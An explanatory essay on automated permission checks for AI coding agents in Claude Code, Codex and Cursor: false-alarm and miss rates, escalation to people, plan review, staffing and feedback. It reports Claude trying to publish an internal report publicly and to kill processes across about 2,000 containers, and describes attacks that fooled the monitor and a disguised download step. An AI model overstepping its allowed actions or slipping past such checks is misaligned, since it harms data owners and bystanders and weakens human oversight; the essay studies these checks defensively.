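Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code, is now the most prominent design for handing over only a few cases to a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, but not for sessions that run without a user or under Claude Code's configuration for American health-privacy law.

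Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files skip the check. A fast filter examines the rest and gives a one-word verdict. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, this filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter stops cut that rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from about 7% to 17%.

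When the check blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is present.

At a rate of 0.4%, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries if they were independent. A run of three therefore suggests either that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or that the check keeps wrongly blocking the same harmless request. A person is useful in both cases. But the trigger depends on persistence, not on the size of the possible loss. An agent that tries something disastrous once, and then finds a route that the check wrongly allows, may never set it off.

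*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar feature in the coding tool Cursor. The check can open files before deciding whether to allow an action, since a command that runs a script may be safe or dangerous depending on the script's contents. Cursor tested the check on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases. It also ran the same cases repeatedly, because a check that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions.

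| System | What the check reviews | Share blocked | When a person hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions beyond reading files and editing the project | 0.4% of harmless actions in an early test | When the agent asks, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex | Requests to act outside a restricted area | About 1% of requests | When the agent finds no safer route |
| Cursor | Actions not already covered by a list of safe commands or a restricted area | About 4% of reviewed actions | In about 7% of chats |

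The percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which check is strictest. At Cursor's rate, a developer who starts 20 chats a day would be interrupted in one or two of them, which leaves time to think about each interruption. But Cursor doesn't report how many dangerous actions its check misses, so the rate could be low because the check is accurate or because it is too lenient.

When OpenAI's Codex needs to operate other applications on the user's computer, the request for access to each one still goes directly to the user, according to OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that the check covers only requests to leave the restricted area, so it can't catch harm done within that area.

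Anthropic reports that in flagged production sessions, the check kept its advantage over manual approval at every level of severity. It also describes three actions that the check stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. These examples show that the check can prevent real damage, but a company is more likely to hear about the actions its check stops than about those it misses.

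### Do people examine plans more carefully?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, perhaps because people consider a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. If so, deployers should ask users to approve plans and leave single actions to an automated check.

But the figures could arise without any difference in attention. A plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. If users objected to 3% of decisions wherever they appeared, they would reject 39% of 16-decision plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Many rejections may also be requests for an extra feature rather than responses to a failure.

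Researchers could separate the explanations by putting the same dangerous step into a plan for some users and into a single request for others, then comparing how often each group noticed it. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers covered only the single requests.

Plans may be worth reviewing even if people read them no more carefully than single requests. If a plan takes two minutes to read and a single request takes ten seconds, users spend a little over five minutes per rejection in both cases. But rejecting a bad plan can save hours of work in the wrong direction. An agent can still depart from a good plan after the user approves it, so the automated check is still necessary.

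### Specialist overseers or mixed roles

A company that escalates cases to staff has to decide whether those staff should do anything else. Wang and colleagues, who analysed the Taobao experiment, argue that specialists might notice an annoyed customer sooner and step in more willingly. But specialists would spend all day with customers the agent had already frustrated, and could lose touch with ordinary cases. Staff with mixed roles keep their skills, and at Taobao they gave better service in their other chats, but they may be busy when the agent needs them.

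The experiment tested only mixed roles, so its implications for specialists are predictions. The cost of keeping specialists available is easier to estimate. Suppose a team gets 12 escalations an hour at random times, and each takes six minutes. The Erlang C formula, which also applies to pooled remote helpers, shows that with four specialists only about one escalation in 27 has to wait. But each specialist is busy just 30% of the time, so a company will be tempted to give them other work.

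It could fill that time with work that people can drop at once, such as checking a random sample of the agent's finished cases. Staff could also take turns as the specialist for a shift and handle ordinary cases on other days. This would limit both the strain and the loss of skill, though no experiment seems to have compared such a rota with the alternatives.

Pay can undermine any of these arrangements. Taobao paid a flat rate for standardised chats, so workers who took over a chat before the software required it did extra work for no extra pay, although early takeovers seemed to help customers. Paying for the time a rescue takes would fix that. A quality bonus for rescued chats could also help, but it should be based on comparisons with other rescued chats, or workers will lose money because the agent annoyed the customer.

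To handle peaks in escalations, a deployer can keep staff in reserve, borrow them from other work, give the agent fewer tasks or raise the threshold for escalating. Only raising the threshold seems to cost the deployer nothing, because customers bear the losses from cases that no longer reach a person.

### Feeding failures back

Each escalation shows what an agent couldn't do, but staff may fix the case without telling the vendor. Anthropic could test the early version of its check on only 52 real examples of overreaching actions, because someone has to notice, save and label each one. Feedback helps when vendors get it. After Apollo Research shared attacks that had fooled the check, Anthropic improved it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

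Escalated cases alone give a misleading picture of an agent's reliability, since nobody checks the answers it was confident about. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence. The first three answers staff review at that level have about a one-in-three chance of all being right. If the deployer then trusts the agent completely at that level, it will stop sending such cases for review and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the agent is less reliable than it looks until enough reviews have come back.

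A simpler remedy is to check some confident answers at random. If an agent finishes 19,000 tasks a month without escalating and 2% are wrong, there are 380 silent failures. A random sample of 400 of those tasks would contain about eight failures, enough to show that the failure rate is probably between 1% and 4% and to give the vendor examples of errors the agent didn't escalate.

### Who absorbs what the check misses

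Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, agreed in August 2026 that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work. But Willison pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check missed in Anthropic's experiment, and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims.

Willison worries most about an attack that looks like ordinary work. The instructions for a piece of software might include a step to download some model files with a particular tool before running the tests, and the tool might steal every file it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of the check could stop this. Escalation probably wouldn't help either, because a person who saw the command would have little reason to refuse it.

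Willison therefore prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. This reduces L, the loss from a failure, in the threshold rule, and it works even when nobody can estimate p. But an agent with no access to a live database can't repair it, and Anthropic notes that someone has to configure a restricted environment for each new ability.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A check that misses 11% of the dangerous actions lets through 11 a month, and no one gets the chance to refuse them. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, but they can do so only if they know such a change is coming. In another of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers during a long session and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running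 on hundreds of chips. If the check hadn't stopped it, much of the repair could have fallen to the people running those jobs, who may have had nothing to do with the session.
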